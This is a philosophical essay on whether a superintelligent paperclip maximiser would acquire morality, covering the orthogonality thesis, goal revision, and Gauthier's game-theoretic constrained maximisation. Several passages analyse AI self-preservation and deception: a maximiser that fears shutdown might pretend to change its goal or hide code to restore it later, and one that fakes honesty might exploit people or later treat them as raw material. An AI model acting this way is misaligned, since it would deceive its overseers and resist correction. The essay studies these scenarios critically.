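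Müller and Cannon list thoughts that the Go machine is supposed to be unable to have, such as that keeping a promise is better than breaking it. They find the line between these and the thoughts it can have arbitrary. Häggström's distinction between being able to consider a thought and being able to conclude that it is true also explains where this line falls. A superintelligence can consider any thought that we can. But if "better" only means "leads to more wins at Go", the machine will reject the thought about promises, just as it will reject the claim that killing all humans has negative utility.

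Some of the thoughts on the list need no such treatment. One is that world domination would involve suppressing others, which may cause suffering and violate rights. The part about suffering is a prediction, and a machine planning to dominate the world would have good reason to make it. Another is that consistent goals are better than inconsistent ones, which the machine might well accept because inconsistent goals would make it lose games. So the machine could have many of the supposedly forbidden thoughts while using them only to win.

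Häggström admits that his reply fails if "better" has an objective meaning that motivates anyone who understands it. He also describes a position between that view and the orthogonality thesis, which he credits to Armstrong. If the orthogonality thesis is right, an agent that revises its goal could settle on almost any goal, whereas if objective morality compels every intelligent agent, it could settle on only one. In the intermediate position, there might be a moderate number of stable goals, and an agent that starts near one of them would end up adopting it. Nobody has shown that such goals exist, but if they do, designers would have to find out which are good for us and start the AI close to one of those.

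Dung argues that Müller and Cannon give good reasons to think a superintelligence would be *able* to reconsider its goal, but that it would also need a *motive* to change it. A paperclip maximiser is motivated to do only what leads to more paperclips, and changing its goal usually leads to fewer. Müller and Cannon consider an agent that has moral insight but lacks moral motivation. They say that anyone who relies on this possibility must argue for it, and no longer needs the orthogonality thesis. Dung, however, thinks the thesis was always about this possibility.

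### Why people revise their goals

If agents always judged possible new goals by their current ones, it would be puzzling that people change their goals. Dung offers two answers. The first is that we might regard basic biological drives as our real final goals. People change careers and religions, but they don't decide to stop wanting food or oxygen, and the maximiser's desire for paperclips may be like the desire to breathe.

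This argument works better for breathing than for most of what people care about. Hunger strikers remain hungry, so in one sense they haven't revised the drive, but it no longer controls what they do. If final goals are whatever ultimately governs behaviour, the hunger striker's cause is a better candidate than food. It is also hard to believe that someone who goes to prison for a principle is indirectly serving a biological drive. And if anything that argument and experience can change doesn't count as a final goal, the claim that humans never revise their final goals is true only by definition.

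Dung's other answer is that humans and AI systems get their goals in different ways. In reinforcement learning, a common method of training AI, designers choose a reward function, which scores what the system does, and training adjusts the system to score higher. Dung points out that designers can train a system to excel at almost any reward function, as long as rewards aren't too rare. He mentions game-playing systems that exploit a badly chosen reward by circling forever to collect points, and whose skill gives them no tendency to notice that this is pointless.

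These examples support the orthogonality thesis for these systems, but they don't explain the difference from humans. Natural selection also gave us pleasures and pains that we didn't choose by reasoning, and we still revise our goals. The AI that learned to go right instead of collecting the coin shows that the reward function doesn't determine what a trained system will aim at. Dung leaves open whether training on almost any reward could produce a system that can handle a wide range of real-world tasks, and whether his point extends beyond reinforcement learning.

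Häggström's better explanation is that people don't know what their final goals are. We try out different lives until one seems to suit us, and our uncertainty makes it easy for other people and our culture to influence us. A superintelligent maximiser would know exactly what it wanted. He compares it to a heroin addict who robs his mother to pay for the next dose, which is about as close as people come to having a single goal. On this view, our flexibility is a sign of confusion rather than greater intelligence.

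"Confusion" may be too unkind, because people also care about many things at once. A banker who gives up money for her family can judge her ambition by her love for her children, without standing outside all her values. Müller and Cannon themselves note that we often reflect on goals when two of them conflict. An agent that values only paperclips has nothing else to weigh them against, but an agent with several competing aims could revise one in light of the others. How it revised that aim would depend on what the others were.

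### Learning about people and learning to care

Dung's distinction between ability and motive assumes that an agent can develop one without the other. Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, gives reasons to doubt this. He defines *sensitivity* to ethical concerns as a reliable capacity to detect what matters ethically and to respond appropriately. He hypothesizes a "root connection" between the full development of this capacity and the capacity to respond well to evidence. If he is right, removing an agent's ethical sensitivity would seriously damage the rest of its intelligence.

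His case begins with infants. A baby depends on the people around her, so she has to learn to predict them. By nine months she can recognise other people's goals from their behaviour, and over the next few years she learns that others may want and believe different things from her. To predict them better, she has to represent the social world from points of view besides her own. She also has to trust people before she has evidence that they are reliable, because otherwise she could never gather it. Without encouragement, toddlers will help a stranger finish a task and share what they gain from working with someone. Three- and four-year-olds in a range of cultures resist rules from adults in authority when they think the rules are unduly harmful or unfair.

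Adults also seem to make moral judgements with general-purpose abilities. Brain-imaging studies connect these judgements to a network of regions that people also use for remembering, imagining the future and working out what others are thinking. Railton also polled his students informally about runaway trolleys. In one case, you can save five workers only by beckoning to a man, who will step onto the track and die. Between 60 and 70 per cent of students say that you should not beckon. In another, you wave five workers off the track, and another man who sees you wave steps onto it and dies. Between 70 and 90 per cent say that you should wave. Most students would trust a roommate less for beckoning, but not for waving. Railton suspects that students ask what kind of person would do each act, using what they know about predicting people. He calls the polls only suggestive.

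Railton offers psychopathy as evidence of what happens when moral development fails. He cites research in which psychopaths have serious deficits in attention, impulse control and the ability to foresee bad outcomes, even for themselves, and so have trouble keeping to long-term plans. This fits his hypothesis, but a common cause could also explain it. Poor attention, for instance, might interfere both with learning to plan and with learning to notice other people's distress, without the lack of concern itself impairing planning. An AI could lack concern for others without having such a deficit, and so might still plan well.

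Railton also acknowledges that people with "Machiavellian" personalities can be quite intelligent and do well for a long time by taking advantage of others. He answers that exploiting a community that produces knowledge is different from building and sustaining one. A group of self-driving cars that pooled their data would learn to drive safely much faster than cars that each kept their data for private advantage. This is a good argument about communities, but a single machine could learn from the knowledge that an honest community had already built.

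If the hypothesis is true, a system that becomes intelligent by living and working among others should acquire moral sensitivity by default. This would matter because many AI systems might develop this way. But as Dung points out, Railton does not claim that this is the only way to build a superintelligence, so his argument does not rule out a paperclip maximiser.

Dung's main objection is that even an agent with excellent moral abilities may lack a motive to use them. This is slightly hasty, because Railton's "sensitivity" already includes responding appropriately. But Railton's evidence supports the link with detecting more strongly than the link with responding. To predict people, an agent must represent what they want, but it need not give their wants any intrinsic weight, and Railton mentions these as separate things an artificial system might do. Infants do both, but they start with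 dispositions to trust and cooperate, and he suggests equipping machines with similar ones. A machine that started with only the goal of making paperclips might trust and cooperate in order to learn quickly, and stop when doing so was no longer useful.

### Goals that need interpreting

The discussion so far has assumed that the maximiser has a finished goal to preserve. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, argues that a superintelligence with a complex goal could not start out with a finished one, and that even "maximise paperclips" leaves a great deal open. It doesn't specify whether staples count as paperclips, or whether a clip counts if it is 20 nanometres long, exists only in a computer simulation, or can never be used because the agent has turned all the people and paper into more clips. If unusable clips don't count, the maximiser is considerably less dangerous.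 Programmers couldn't settle every such question in advance, so the agent would have to learn what its final goal is. Petersen thinks that learning a final goal amounts to reasoning about it, and that this reasoning can include ethics.

He raises a difficulty for his own view, *Hume's dilemma*. An agent can learn an instrumental goal by checking whether it helps with a further goal. But if it corrects its final goal because the goal falls short of some standard, that standard seems to have been its real final goal all along. If it changes the goal for no reason, it hasn't learned anything. Yet people do seem to learn what they want. When Scrooge comes to value good cheer more than money, we think his values have changed and improved. We could say that he wanted happiness all along and has found a better means to it, but "happiness" is so vague that finding the means is hard to tell apart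 from deciding what the goal is.

Petersen proposes that an agent can refine a vague goal by looking for *coherence*, a good fit among its beliefs, its plans and the possible versions of its goal. He thinks this standard can guide reasoning without being specific enough to count as a goal itself. Coherence alone would not make an agent good, and he cites the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who seeks to maximise suffering. So he argues that a superintelligence would also have certain beliefs that, combined with coherence, would make it ethical.

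These beliefs concern the boundaries between agents. Petersen returns to Parfit's example of a man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. In the philosopher Sharon Street's version, a character named Hortense books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little on anaesthetic. She knows that on Tuesday she will be horrified and cancel, so she must plot against her future self, perhaps by hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital. Petersen concludes that a coherent agent must be able to cooperate with its future selves.

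Software can copy itself and exchange parts, so an AI's future self may not differ sharply from a descendant that carries on its project. Petersen thinks the agent would see itself as one stage in a continuing project whose earlier stages include its human designers. To learn its goal, it would ask what they wanted paperclips for, and would conclude that its goal is to make *useful* paperclips. Even if the designers were malicious, their goals developed from those of other people, with no sharp lines between them. The agent would therefore end up looking for coherence among everyone's goals, which Petersen says "plausibly just is ethical reasoning."

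The step from successors to designers is the weakest. An agent cares about its successors because they will carry out its goal, but it doesn't follow that it must care what its designers intended. A woman may fully understand that her parents had her so that someone would inherit the farm, and still choose a different career. For an AI that is unsure what "paperclip" means, the designers' intentions matter only if it assumes the right meaning is the one they had in mind. If the designers built in that assumption, the AI started with some deference to human wishes and did not acquire it by becoming intelligent.

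Uncertainty about a goal does not by itself make an agent cautious either. Petersen discusses a design for learning values in which the agent gives each possible utility function a probability of being the right one and acts on the weighted average. Suppose that an agent thinks there is a 0.1 chance that any tiny loop of wire counts as a paperclip, and a 0.9 chance that only a clip somebody can use counts. It can make a million useless loops, which would leave nobody alive, or 10,000 usable clips:

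Useless loops: 0.1 × 1,000,000 + 0.9 × 0 = 100,000

Usable clips: 0.1 × 10,000 + 0.9 × 10,000 = 10,000

The agent makes the loops, although it is 90 per cent sure that they are not paperclips. If it instead scored each option as a share of the best result possible under each meaning of "paperclip", the loops would score 0.1 and the usable clips 0.901, and people would survive. Both methods are consistent, so the agent needs something besides consistency to choose between them.

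Petersen gives about a 30 per cent chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical. He says the claims his argument needs are much less plausible together than separately. For comparison, six independent claims that were each 80 per cent likely would all be true about 26 per cent of the time.

### A goal with nothing left to interpret

Petersen admits that his argument does not apply to an agent whose goal is simple and needs no learning. Someone might define a paperclip by its exact alloy, shape and range of sizes, and give an agent the goal of making as many as possible. If that were enough to produce a superintelligence, he says, "we would still be in serious trouble." An even simpler goal would be to increase a number stored at a particular place in the agent's memory.

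He is inclined to think that such agents might be impossible. He suggests, only as a possibility, that a goal may get part of its content from the ways an agent can pursue it. An agent able to take over the world might then have a complex goal, however short its utility function was. But he seems to confuse the goal with the plan for achieving it. For example, the rule for checkmate stays the same even though winning at chess requires enormously varied play.

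A more serious possibility is that the agent discovers its goal rests on a mistake about the world. Suppose its goal were to maximise the number of souls in heaven, and it then learned that there is no heaven. It would have to reinterpret the goal or do without it. A goal of making paperclips could run into the same problem, because even an exact description of their alloy assumes a theory of matter, which a superintelligence might replace with a better one. But if atoms turned out to be patterns in something more fundamental, the agent could look for the patterns that correspond to paperclips, and nothing in that search would direct it towards human welfare.

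Petersen's argument therefore gives some support to the idea that an agent with a vague goal would have to deliberate about it, and might change its final goal by doing so. It gives much less support to the idea that the result would be moral. An agent with an exact goal would have little need to deliberate about it at all.

### When changing the goal pays

An agent that usually protects its goal would still change it if it calculated that changing served the goal better. Häggström imagines that a more powerful AI captures the paperclip maximiser, reads its code and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the maximiser refuses, the captor will destroy it and every paperclip the captor comes across. If it obeys, the captor will build and maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips, the size of Mount Kebnekaise in Sweden. Obeying leads to far more paperclips, so the maximiser rewrites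 its goal and from then on really does care about ecosystems. Häggström notes that this outcome depends on how the agent makes decisions. Under one recent and disputed theory of rational choice, it would resist such threats, partly because others have less reason to threaten an agent known to resist.

James Miller, Roman Yampolskiy and Häggström study exceptions of this kind in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*. They expect an agent to change its goal mainly when three conditions hold. It must expect to do better by its *old* utility function if it changes, it must care how other agents will treat it, and the others must be able to see at least part of its utility function. How much it changes depends on its surroundings:

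| The agent's surroundings | What happens to its goal |
|---|---|
| It is far more powerful than everyone else | It keeps its original goal |
| A few others are powerful enough to matter | It probably changes its goal somewhat, to affect how they treat it |
| Many equal rivals compete, and falling slightly behind means death | It gives up almost all of its original goal |

In the paper's opening story, a paperclip maximiser of roughly human intelligence fears that its programmers will turn it off. It gives their wishes as much weight as paperclips, and later gives a third of the weight to human flourishing, because being trustworthy makes it safer. When it finally becomes powerful enough to turn everyone into paperclips, it no longer wants to. This is the closest the paper comes to an agent that starts with a simple objective and acquires genuine concern for people. But at the start, the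 maximiser would have done even better by only pretending to change. It might also have really changed while hiding a program that would later restore its old goal. Other agents would know this and look for evidence that was hard to fake.

Many of the goal changes that would benefit an agent have nothing to do with kindness. If two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing, one that visibly hates receiving less than $80 will probably get $80, though two such agents would both get nothing. An agent might also make its threats more credible so that it can blackmail others, or make itself strongly averse to giving in to blackmail. In one of the paper's examples, a paperclip maximiser expects to meet enemies who will want to hurt it, so it makes itself hate green paperclips and lets everyone know. The enemies then produce green paperclips to torment it, and the universe contains more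 paperclips, as it originally wanted.

An agent that changes its goal for good reasons may also be led into a second change that defeats the purpose of the first. In another of the paper's examples, a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser become allies and adopt a shared goal that weights paperclips and thumbtacks equally. They then meet a powerful AI that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips and threatens war unless they adopt its goal. Suppose that war would leave 100 paperclips and 100 thumbtacks, and surrender would leave no paperclips and 1,000 thumbtacks. By the shared goal, war scores 100 and surrender 500, so both surrender, and the former paperclip maximiser ends up hating paperclips. To prevent this, its first change should have included a clause forbidding later changes unless they were also good by its original goal. Such a clause would help protect the original goal, but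 it might make partners less willing to trust the new one.

An agent is under the most pressure to change its goal when it has many equal rivals. Suppose agents that give more weight to influencing others get more resources, and those with fewer resources die. Each agent must then keep increasing that weight, unless they can all agree on a limit. Miller and colleagues expect the survivors to have nearly the same utility function, or perhaps a stable mixture of aggressive and passive ones. Very different minds would converge, but on whatever helps an agent survive. That might include loyalty to allies if rivals could see who treated allies well, but it would include concern for people outside the alliance only if that also helped.

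## Would moral constraints serve a simple goal?

A paperclip maximiser that cares nothing for other agents may still need things from them. According to Bostrom's *instrumental convergence* thesis, agents with very different final goals would tend to pursue many of the same instrumental ones. An agent can achieve almost any goal more easily if it stays in existence, keeps its present goal, improves its reasoning and technology, and controls more energy and raw material. A paperclip maximiser and a staple maximiser would therefore compete for the same steel. If neither could simply take it, each would have to choose between fighting, trading and cheating. Some philosophers think that agents who chose well would end up with something like morality.

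The agent would accept limits on how it treats others because agents with those limits end up with more paperclips. It could do this without discovering moral facts or doubting the worth of paperclips.

### How two maximisers both lose

Suppose a paperclip maximiser owns a steel mill and a staple maximiser owns a coal mine. Each has a surplus that the other could use, and each must decide whether to ship it before knowing the other's decision. They will never deal again, and no court will punish cheating. An agent that keeps its surplus and receives nothing makes 100,000 of its product. Shipping the surplus lowers the agent's output by 100,000, and receiving the other's surplus raises it by 200,000.

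| | Staple maximiser ships | Staple maximiser keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclip maximiser ships | 200,000 paperclips, 200,000 staples | 0 paperclips, 300,000 staples |
| Paperclip maximiser keeps | 300,000 paperclips, 0 staples | 100,000 paperclips, 100,000 staples |

If the coal is coming, the paperclip maximiser makes 300,000 paperclips by keeping its steel and 200,000 by shipping it. If the coal isn't coming, it makes 100,000 by keeping the steel and none by shipping it. It makes 100,000 more by keeping the steel in either case, and the staple maximiser can reason the same way about its coal. So both keep what they have and each makes 100,000, although each would have made 200,000 if both had shipped. Neither bears the other any ill will, and more intelligence would only make them surer of their reasoning.

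This is the *prisoner's dilemma*, named after a story about two suspects in separate cells. Each will get a lighter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both kept silent than if both confessed. Philipps (1994), in *Artificial Morality and Artificial Law*, notes that contracts have the same structure wherever no state can enforce them.

Agents can often escape the dilemma through courts, reputation or repeated dealings. In the 1980s the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran two tournaments in which computer programs played the dilemma against each other many times. A very simple program called TIT FOR TAT won both. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move. But an agent that cooperates to protect its future dealings is still only maximising, over a longer period. If it can foresee which round will be the last,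 it has no reason to keep its word in that round.

### Gauthier's constrained maximiser

The philosopher Gauthier (1986), in *Morals by Agreement*, tried to show that an agent with any goal could do better by being disposed to keep its word, even on occasions when breaking it would gain more. A *straightforward maximiser* always does what it expects to serve its own goal best. A *constrained maximiser* cooperates with those it expects to cooperate, even when cheating them would serve its goal better. Darwall (2022) summarises this rule as keeping mutually beneficial agreements in prisoner's dilemmas and maximising one's own utility in all other situations.

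A constrained maximiser keeps its steel if it expects the coal mine to cheat. It also holds out for a roughly fair share, which Gauthier defines by comparing how much each side gives up. Carlsmith illustrates this with two players who each care only about their own happiness. Compared with having no deal, one could gain at most two and a half days of happiness and the other at most one and two thirds. The fair deal gives each player two thirds of their own maximum gain, so both give up the same proportion.

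A paperclip maximiser might want to become a constrained maximiser because others decide whether to deal with it partly by what kind of agent they take it to be. Gauthier assumes that agents are *translucent*, meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing, but not with certainty. Koons (1994) sets out the argument in *Gauthier and the Rationality of Justice*. An agent is more likely to be taken for a constrained maximiser if it really is one. Agents taken for constrained maximisers get more chances to cooperate, and those chances are valuable because everyone does better under general cooperation than under general cheating.

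The argument also depends on an agent being able to change how it makes decisions. People can do this only to a degree, but a machine able to rewrite its code might do it precisely. Koons mentions that an agent could get nearly the same effect by altering its utility function to give the lowest possible score to deliberately breaking an agreement. The paperclip maximiser would then ship its steel even after the coal had arrived, and end up with 200,000 paperclips when it could have had 300,000. Because the agent gives up paperclips at the moment of choice, it is doing more than using moral language strategically.

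### When the constraint pays

Gauthier's model shows how well agents must be able to read each other. Each agent meets a partner drawn at random from a population. Gauthier sets the payoff for exploiting a partner at 1 and the payoff for being exploited at 0. Mutual cooperation gives u″ and no cooperation gives u′, with u″ larger than u′ and both between 0 and 1. Dividing the outputs in the steel and coal example by 300,000 gives u′ = 1/3 and u″ = 2/3.

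A share r of the population are constrained maximisers. When two of them meet, they recognise each other and cooperate with probability p. When one meets a straightforward maximiser, it fails to recognise the threat and is exploited with probability q. Otherwise, neither agent cooperates and both get u′.

A constrained maximiser can therefore count on u′, plus the extra it makes when it finds a partner like itself, minus what it loses when someone exploits it:

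EU(constrained) = u′ + rp(u″ − u′) − (1 − r)qu′

A straightforward maximiser gets u′, plus the extra it makes when it meets a constrained maximiser and exploits it:

EU(straightforward) = u′ + rq(1 − u′)

Constraint pays when the first sum is larger than the second. Cancelling u′ from both sides and dividing by rq(u″ − u′) gives the condition:

p/q > (1 − u′)/(u″ − u′) + (1 − r)u′/(r(u″ − u′))

The left side measures how much more likely constrained maximisers are to recognise each other than to be fooled. The first term on the right compares what a cheat gains with what honest partners gain. The second is the loss from being cheated, which grows as constrained maximisers become rarer. In the steel and coal example, the first term is 2. If half the population are constrained maximisers, the second term is 1, so the threshold is 3.

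Suppose p is 0.8 and q is 0.2, a ratio of 4. Constrained maximisers can then expect 130,000 paperclips from each encounter, and straightforward maximisers 120,000. If p falls to 0.6 and q rises to 0.3, the ratio is 2, and constrained maximisers can expect 115,000 while straightforward maximisers can expect 130,000.

| Share of constrained maximisers | p/q must be greater than |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2.1 |
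| 50% | 3 |
| 10% | 11 |
| 1% | 101 |

The gains from cooperation matter as much as the makeup of the population. If cooperating raised output only from 100,000 to 120,000, the threshold in an evenly divided population would be 15.

Gauthier claims only that constrained maximisers can expect to do better if there are enough of them and they are reasonably good at telling each other from cheats. His argument does not prove that every rational agent will become constrained, because an agent surrounded by straightforward maximisers has no reason to be the first to adopt constraints.

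The condition also treats the rest of the population as fixed. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, improves the model by allowing for accidental exploitation, which could happen when one constrained maximiser recognises another but is not recognised in return. He objects that even the improved argument applies only to a single agent entering a population of simple rule-followers who do not choose rationally themselves. If everyone chooses at once, r depends on all their choices, so each agent has to guess what the others will do. With these payoffs and a ratio of 4, an agent should be constrained if it expects most others to be, but not if it expects only a tenth to be, and either expectation could be self-fulfilling.

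### Keeping a deal that has already paid

Once the coal has arrived, the paperclip maximiser would get more paperclips by breaking the agreement. Gauthier nevertheless holds that keeping it is rational. As MacIntosh outlines the argument in *Two Gauthiers?*, it is rational to acquire a disposition to keep such agreements because it brings the highest utility an agent can get in practice, and once the agent has the disposition, acting on it is rational too.

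Carlsmith doubts that an act is rational just because it was rational to acquire the disposition to do it. He imagines that Eccentric Ed offers you ten million dollars to press a button that will, for the next four hours, dispose you to tear out a handful of your hair whenever somebody shouts "Eureka!" You press it and take the money home, where your roommate shouts the word. It was rational to acquire the disposition, but Carlsmith is inclined to think that tearing out your hair is not rational. By 2013 Gauthier himself had stopped describing rational agents as constraining the pursuit of their own utility.

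Whether we call the later act rational matters little for predicting what a machine will do. An agent that can commit itself in advance to shipping the steel, and expects others to notice, has a reason to do so. Carlsmith isn't much troubled by the question either, and is happy to pay in cases like Parfit's hitchhiker, where a driver will rescue you from the desert only if he foresees that you will pay him once you reach town.

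His more serious complaint is about hypothetical agreements. Gauthier's morality consists of the terms agents *would* have agreed on in an ideal bargaining session. But you would also have agreed to tear out your hair at the sight of "Eureka!" if Ed had offered you enough. He didn't, so you have no reason to do it now. Gauthier says the ideal bargain is different because abiding by it brings society as close as possible to a voluntary association. But a paperclip maximiser doesn't value voluntary association for its own sake. It has a reason to keep real agreements with partners who are watching, and perhaps to be an agent others can deal with without bargaining, but these reasons fall well short of a general duty to treat people fairly.

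### Danielson's programs

In *Artificial Morality*, the Canadian philosopher Danielson (1992) tested Gauthier's idea by writing agents in Prolog, a logic programming language, and matching them in tournaments of the prisoner's dilemma and other games. Gauthier's agents can only partly read each other, but Danielson's could examine each other's strategies before moving. As Philipps explains, each game was a single encounter, so the agents had no future dealings to protect, and successful strategies spread by something like natural selection.

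Four of the possible strategies are enough to show what happened. An *unconditional cooperator* always cooperates, and a *straightforward maximiser* cheats anyone who lets it. A *conditional cooperator*, Gauthier's type, cooperates with anyone who will cooperate with it. Danielson added the *reciprocal cooperator*, which cooperates only with those whose cooperation depends on its own. Philipps illustrates the difference between the last two with merchants. The conditional one always sells at a fair price, while the reciprocal one does so only if the buyer bargains.

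The difference appears when an agent meets an unconditional cooperator. The conditional cooperator deals with it honestly, and the reciprocal cooperator cheats it, since it would have cooperated anyway. The steel and coal payoffs, which are not Danielson's own scores, show who benefits. If the four types are equally common and each agent meets all four equally often, the average outputs are:

| Type | With unconditional cooperators | With straightforward maximisers | With conditional cooperators | With reciprocal cooperators | Average |
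|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | 200,000 | 0 | 200,000 | 0 | 100,000 |
| Straightforward maximiser | 300,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 150,000 |
| Conditional cooperator | 200,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 | 175,000 |
| Reciprocal cooperator | 300,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 |

Both kinds of discriminating cooperator beat the straightforward maximiser. This supports Danielson's main claim, that his moral robots do better than their amoral competitors. But the reciprocal cooperator also beats Gauthier's agent, and Danielson found that it tends to displace more tolerant cooperators. Its advantage over Gauthier's agent lasts only while there are trusting agents to exploit, after which the two do equally well.

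Gauthier replied that the reciprocal cooperator is a "moral monster", and Danielson devoted a chapter to the charge. He argues that conditional cooperators help straightforward maximisers survive, because they deal honestly with unconditional cooperators and so sustain the maximisers' prey. A population of reciprocal cooperators drives out both the maximisers and the unconditional cooperators. Philipps likens this to a farmer who kills all the rabbits in his fields so that the foxes will starve. With real people in place of rabbits, he says, the attempt to derive morality from rationality has plainly failed, because it would recommend getting rid of the weak to deprive the wicked of victims.

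I think Danielson has identified what a simple objective would favor, and Philipps has explained why that is not good news. A paperclip maximiser that chose its constraints by how many paperclips they produced would not choose to protect those who trusted it unconditionally. Carlsmith similarly says that Gauthier's definition forbids taking advantage of suckers, even though the general spirit of the project suggests exploiting them.

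Even reciprocal cooperation may not last. Koons, drawing on an objection by Jody Kraus and Jules Coleman, considers agents who differ in the terms they will accept. A *narrowly compliant* agent refuses deals that give it less than a fair share. A *broadly compliant* agent accepts any deal that is better than none. An *unjust* agent insists on the largest share. Narrow agents discourage injustice by refusing unjust terms, but broad agents benefit from this too and can also deal with the unjust when it suits them. In Koons's three-player game, an agent facing one narrow and one unjust partner scores 2 if it is narrow and 3 if it is broad. When all three are narrow, each scores 5, and one that turns broad still scores 5. The agents therefore have no incentive to insist on fair terms, and if enough of them stop doing so, injustice becomes advantageous.

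Koons's remedy is for agents to refuse to deal with the broadly compliant as well as the unjust. They must also refuse anyone who deals with the broadly compliant, anyone who deals with those agents, and so on without end. Danielson's reciprocal cooperators apply only the first stage of this test. They refuse the broadly compliant but still deal with agents who accept them, and Koons argues that a society of reciprocal cooperators would therefore be unstable. Under the full test, if one of three narrowly compliant agents becomes broadly compliant, its score falls from 5 to 0, so fair dealing is stable. But an arrangement in which two unjust agents score 4 each and a submissive one scores 1 is also stable. Koons points out that there are infinitely many definitions of fairness, and agents have to settle on the same one. A paperclip maximiser and a staple maximiser that adopted different definitions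 might reject each other's offers forever.

### Threats

In a prisoner's dilemma, an agent gets others to cooperate by credibly promising to do its part. Other situations, such as the game of *Chicken*, reward threats. Two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses face, but if neither swerves, both may die. Philipps gives another example with the same structure. Two Dutch farmers have fields behind a dike that must be reinforced before a storm. The dike will hold if either works on it, but each would rather the other did the work. If neither does, both lose their fields.

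If one farmer can convince the other that he won't work under any circumstances, the other builds the dike alone. Philipps notes that a bully, who is tough with soft opponents and gives in to tough ones, does well in this game, and that fewer strategies are both moral and rational than in the prisoner's dilemma. Danielson's moral robots also beat their amoral competitors in Chicken, but beating an amoral program does not show that a strategy is kind.

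An agent that can commit itself can make credible threats as well as credible promises. Gauthier tries to exclude threats from his bargaining session by arguing that a threatener wouldn't carry out its threat, because doing so would lower its utility. Carlsmith finds this strange, since Gauthier's agents are supposed to be able to commit themselves to acts that lower their utility. He prefers Gauthier's other argument, that agents might agree in advance not to make threats because carrying them out leaves both sides worse off. This may work for agents of similar strength, but an agent that expected to win most exchanges of threats would have less reason to agree.

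Gauthier also requires bargainers to start from a position that nobody has gained by exploiting others. *Right Constraints?* (Lehning, 1990) quotes this "Lockean proviso", which forbids an agent to leave other people worse off unless it would otherwise be worse off itself. Carlsmith tests the proviso with two men on an island that grows ten units of fruit. Big, who is stronger, takes all the fruit and beats Little until Little grows him a garden worth another five units. Later Big offers to stop the beatings if Little will work voluntarily. Both would gain, but Gauthier would have Little refuse and demand terms based on how things would stand if the beatings had never happened. Carlsmith can't see why Big should give in, since Big can commit himself to refusing fair terms if Little can commit himself to refusing unfair ones.

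Gauthier concedes that agents with superior technology will often be able to violate the proviso and get others to acquiesce, which matters a great deal for advanced AI. His argument for the proviso assumes that the parties are equally rational. He treats superior technology as a kind of superior rationality, so differences in technology break that assumption.

### Agents that can be fooled or ignored

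Whether constraint benefits an agent depends on how well others can detect cheats. The most favourable case for Gauthier is a machine among people who are all constrained maximisers. With the steel and coal payoffs, the threshold is 2, so people must recognise real honesty more than twice as often as they are fooled by faked honesty. Even if they always recognised real honesty (p = 1), a machine that could pass for honest more than half the time would do better by faking. The general problem, as Carlsmith puts it, is that a person's moral standing on this view depends on who is trying to deceive them, so they might be protected against a clumsy confidence trickster but not a skilled one.

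Machines' intentions might also be easier to check than people's. Danielson's programs could examine each other's strategies, and a paperclip maximiser with short, open code could prove its honesty better than any human can. But this would mainly help other agents that could understand the code. People might have to rely on the machine's behaviour, which it could control.

Good detection doesn't protect someone whose cooperation is worth less than the gain from harming him. In another of Carlsmith's cases, Big and Little can each create one happy day for himself or two for the other. Big can also burn Little alive and get three happy days for himself. Big cares only about his own happiness, and cooperation would bring him only two days, so Gauthier's argument gives him no reason to spare Little. If Little could offer only 1.1 days, Big would burn him for 1.2. Big doesn't have to deceive anyone,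 and Little may understand his intentions perfectly.

If a powerful agent gets more by force than by trade, then in the formula u′, its payoff without cooperation, is larger than u″, its payoff with cooperation. The agent then gains nothing by cooperating, and no degree of translucency could make constraint worthwhile. A paperclip maximiser might need human miners and engineers for years and treat them scrupulously, then build machines that do the same work for less. After that, the miners' bodies and the land they farm would be worth more to it as raw material.

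Social contract theories often have trouble protecting animals, future people and anyone too disabled to contribute, and Carlsmith regards this as the objection he can't soften. Some philosophers respond that the contract covers only part of morality and that other reasons protect the helpless. Gauthier can't give this response because he wants to derive morality from the pursuit of arbitrary goals, which need not include any concern for the helpless. The weak might have powerful friends whose wishes count in the bargain, but then their safety depends on somebody else's kindness. Carlsmith worries that people who hope to ground morality in game theory will come to expect paperclip maximisers to turn into "nice cooperative liberals" once they are clever enough.

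### Whether constraint for gain is morality

Suppose an egoist beats up a homeless man for fun and gets away with it. Carlsmith says that on Gauthier's view, the egoist has ultimately made a mistake about his own interests, like failing to save enough for retirement. On this view, the man's suffering matters only because he would have insisted on a rule against such beatings, and the egoist would have gained from the wider agreement. That seems to be the wrong reason, since most of us think the beating was wrong because of what it did to the man.

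The same reasoning would protect things we don't usually think can be wronged. Carlsmith imagines a system with no consciousness that strongly "prefers" people not to carry gummy bears into a certain patch of desert. If cooperating with it brought enough benefits, Gauthier's agents would have the same type of reason to keep gummy bears out of that patch as they have not to beat up a homeless man.

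Carlsmith once thought this objection was more or less decisive, but he now finds it less convincing. He is drawn to the view that what an agent has reason to do depends on what it cares about. On that view, kind people have reason to help the man because they care about him, but a paperclip maximiser has no such reason because it doesn't. Gauthier at least offers the maximiser a reason to hold back, and the reason has to concern paperclips because those are all it cares about. Carlsmith adds that ordinary moral life involves a good deal of reputation and reciprocity, and that we often experience morality as a burden we accept so that we can live together.

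He also takes seriously Gauthier's suggestion that agents who accept constraints could come to care about each other, as people who cooperate well, for example in an orchestra, often do. An agent that must keep working out what its partners want might even find it more efficient to give their wishes some weight for their own sake than to calculate how every decision benefits it. This is the most promising way for instrumental cooperation to become moral motivation, because the agent's final goals would have changed.

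But Carlsmith grants that what comes naturally to people may not come naturally to paperclip maximisers. People who join an orchestra are already capable of affection, whatever their reason for joining. A maximiser might well use "help your partners" as a shortcut. It would have good reason to check occasionally that the shortcut still produced paperclips, and to drop it if it didn't, unless its partners could see it checking and objected. Only then would it have to make its concern for them permanent, and it wouldn't have to extend that concern to anyone else.

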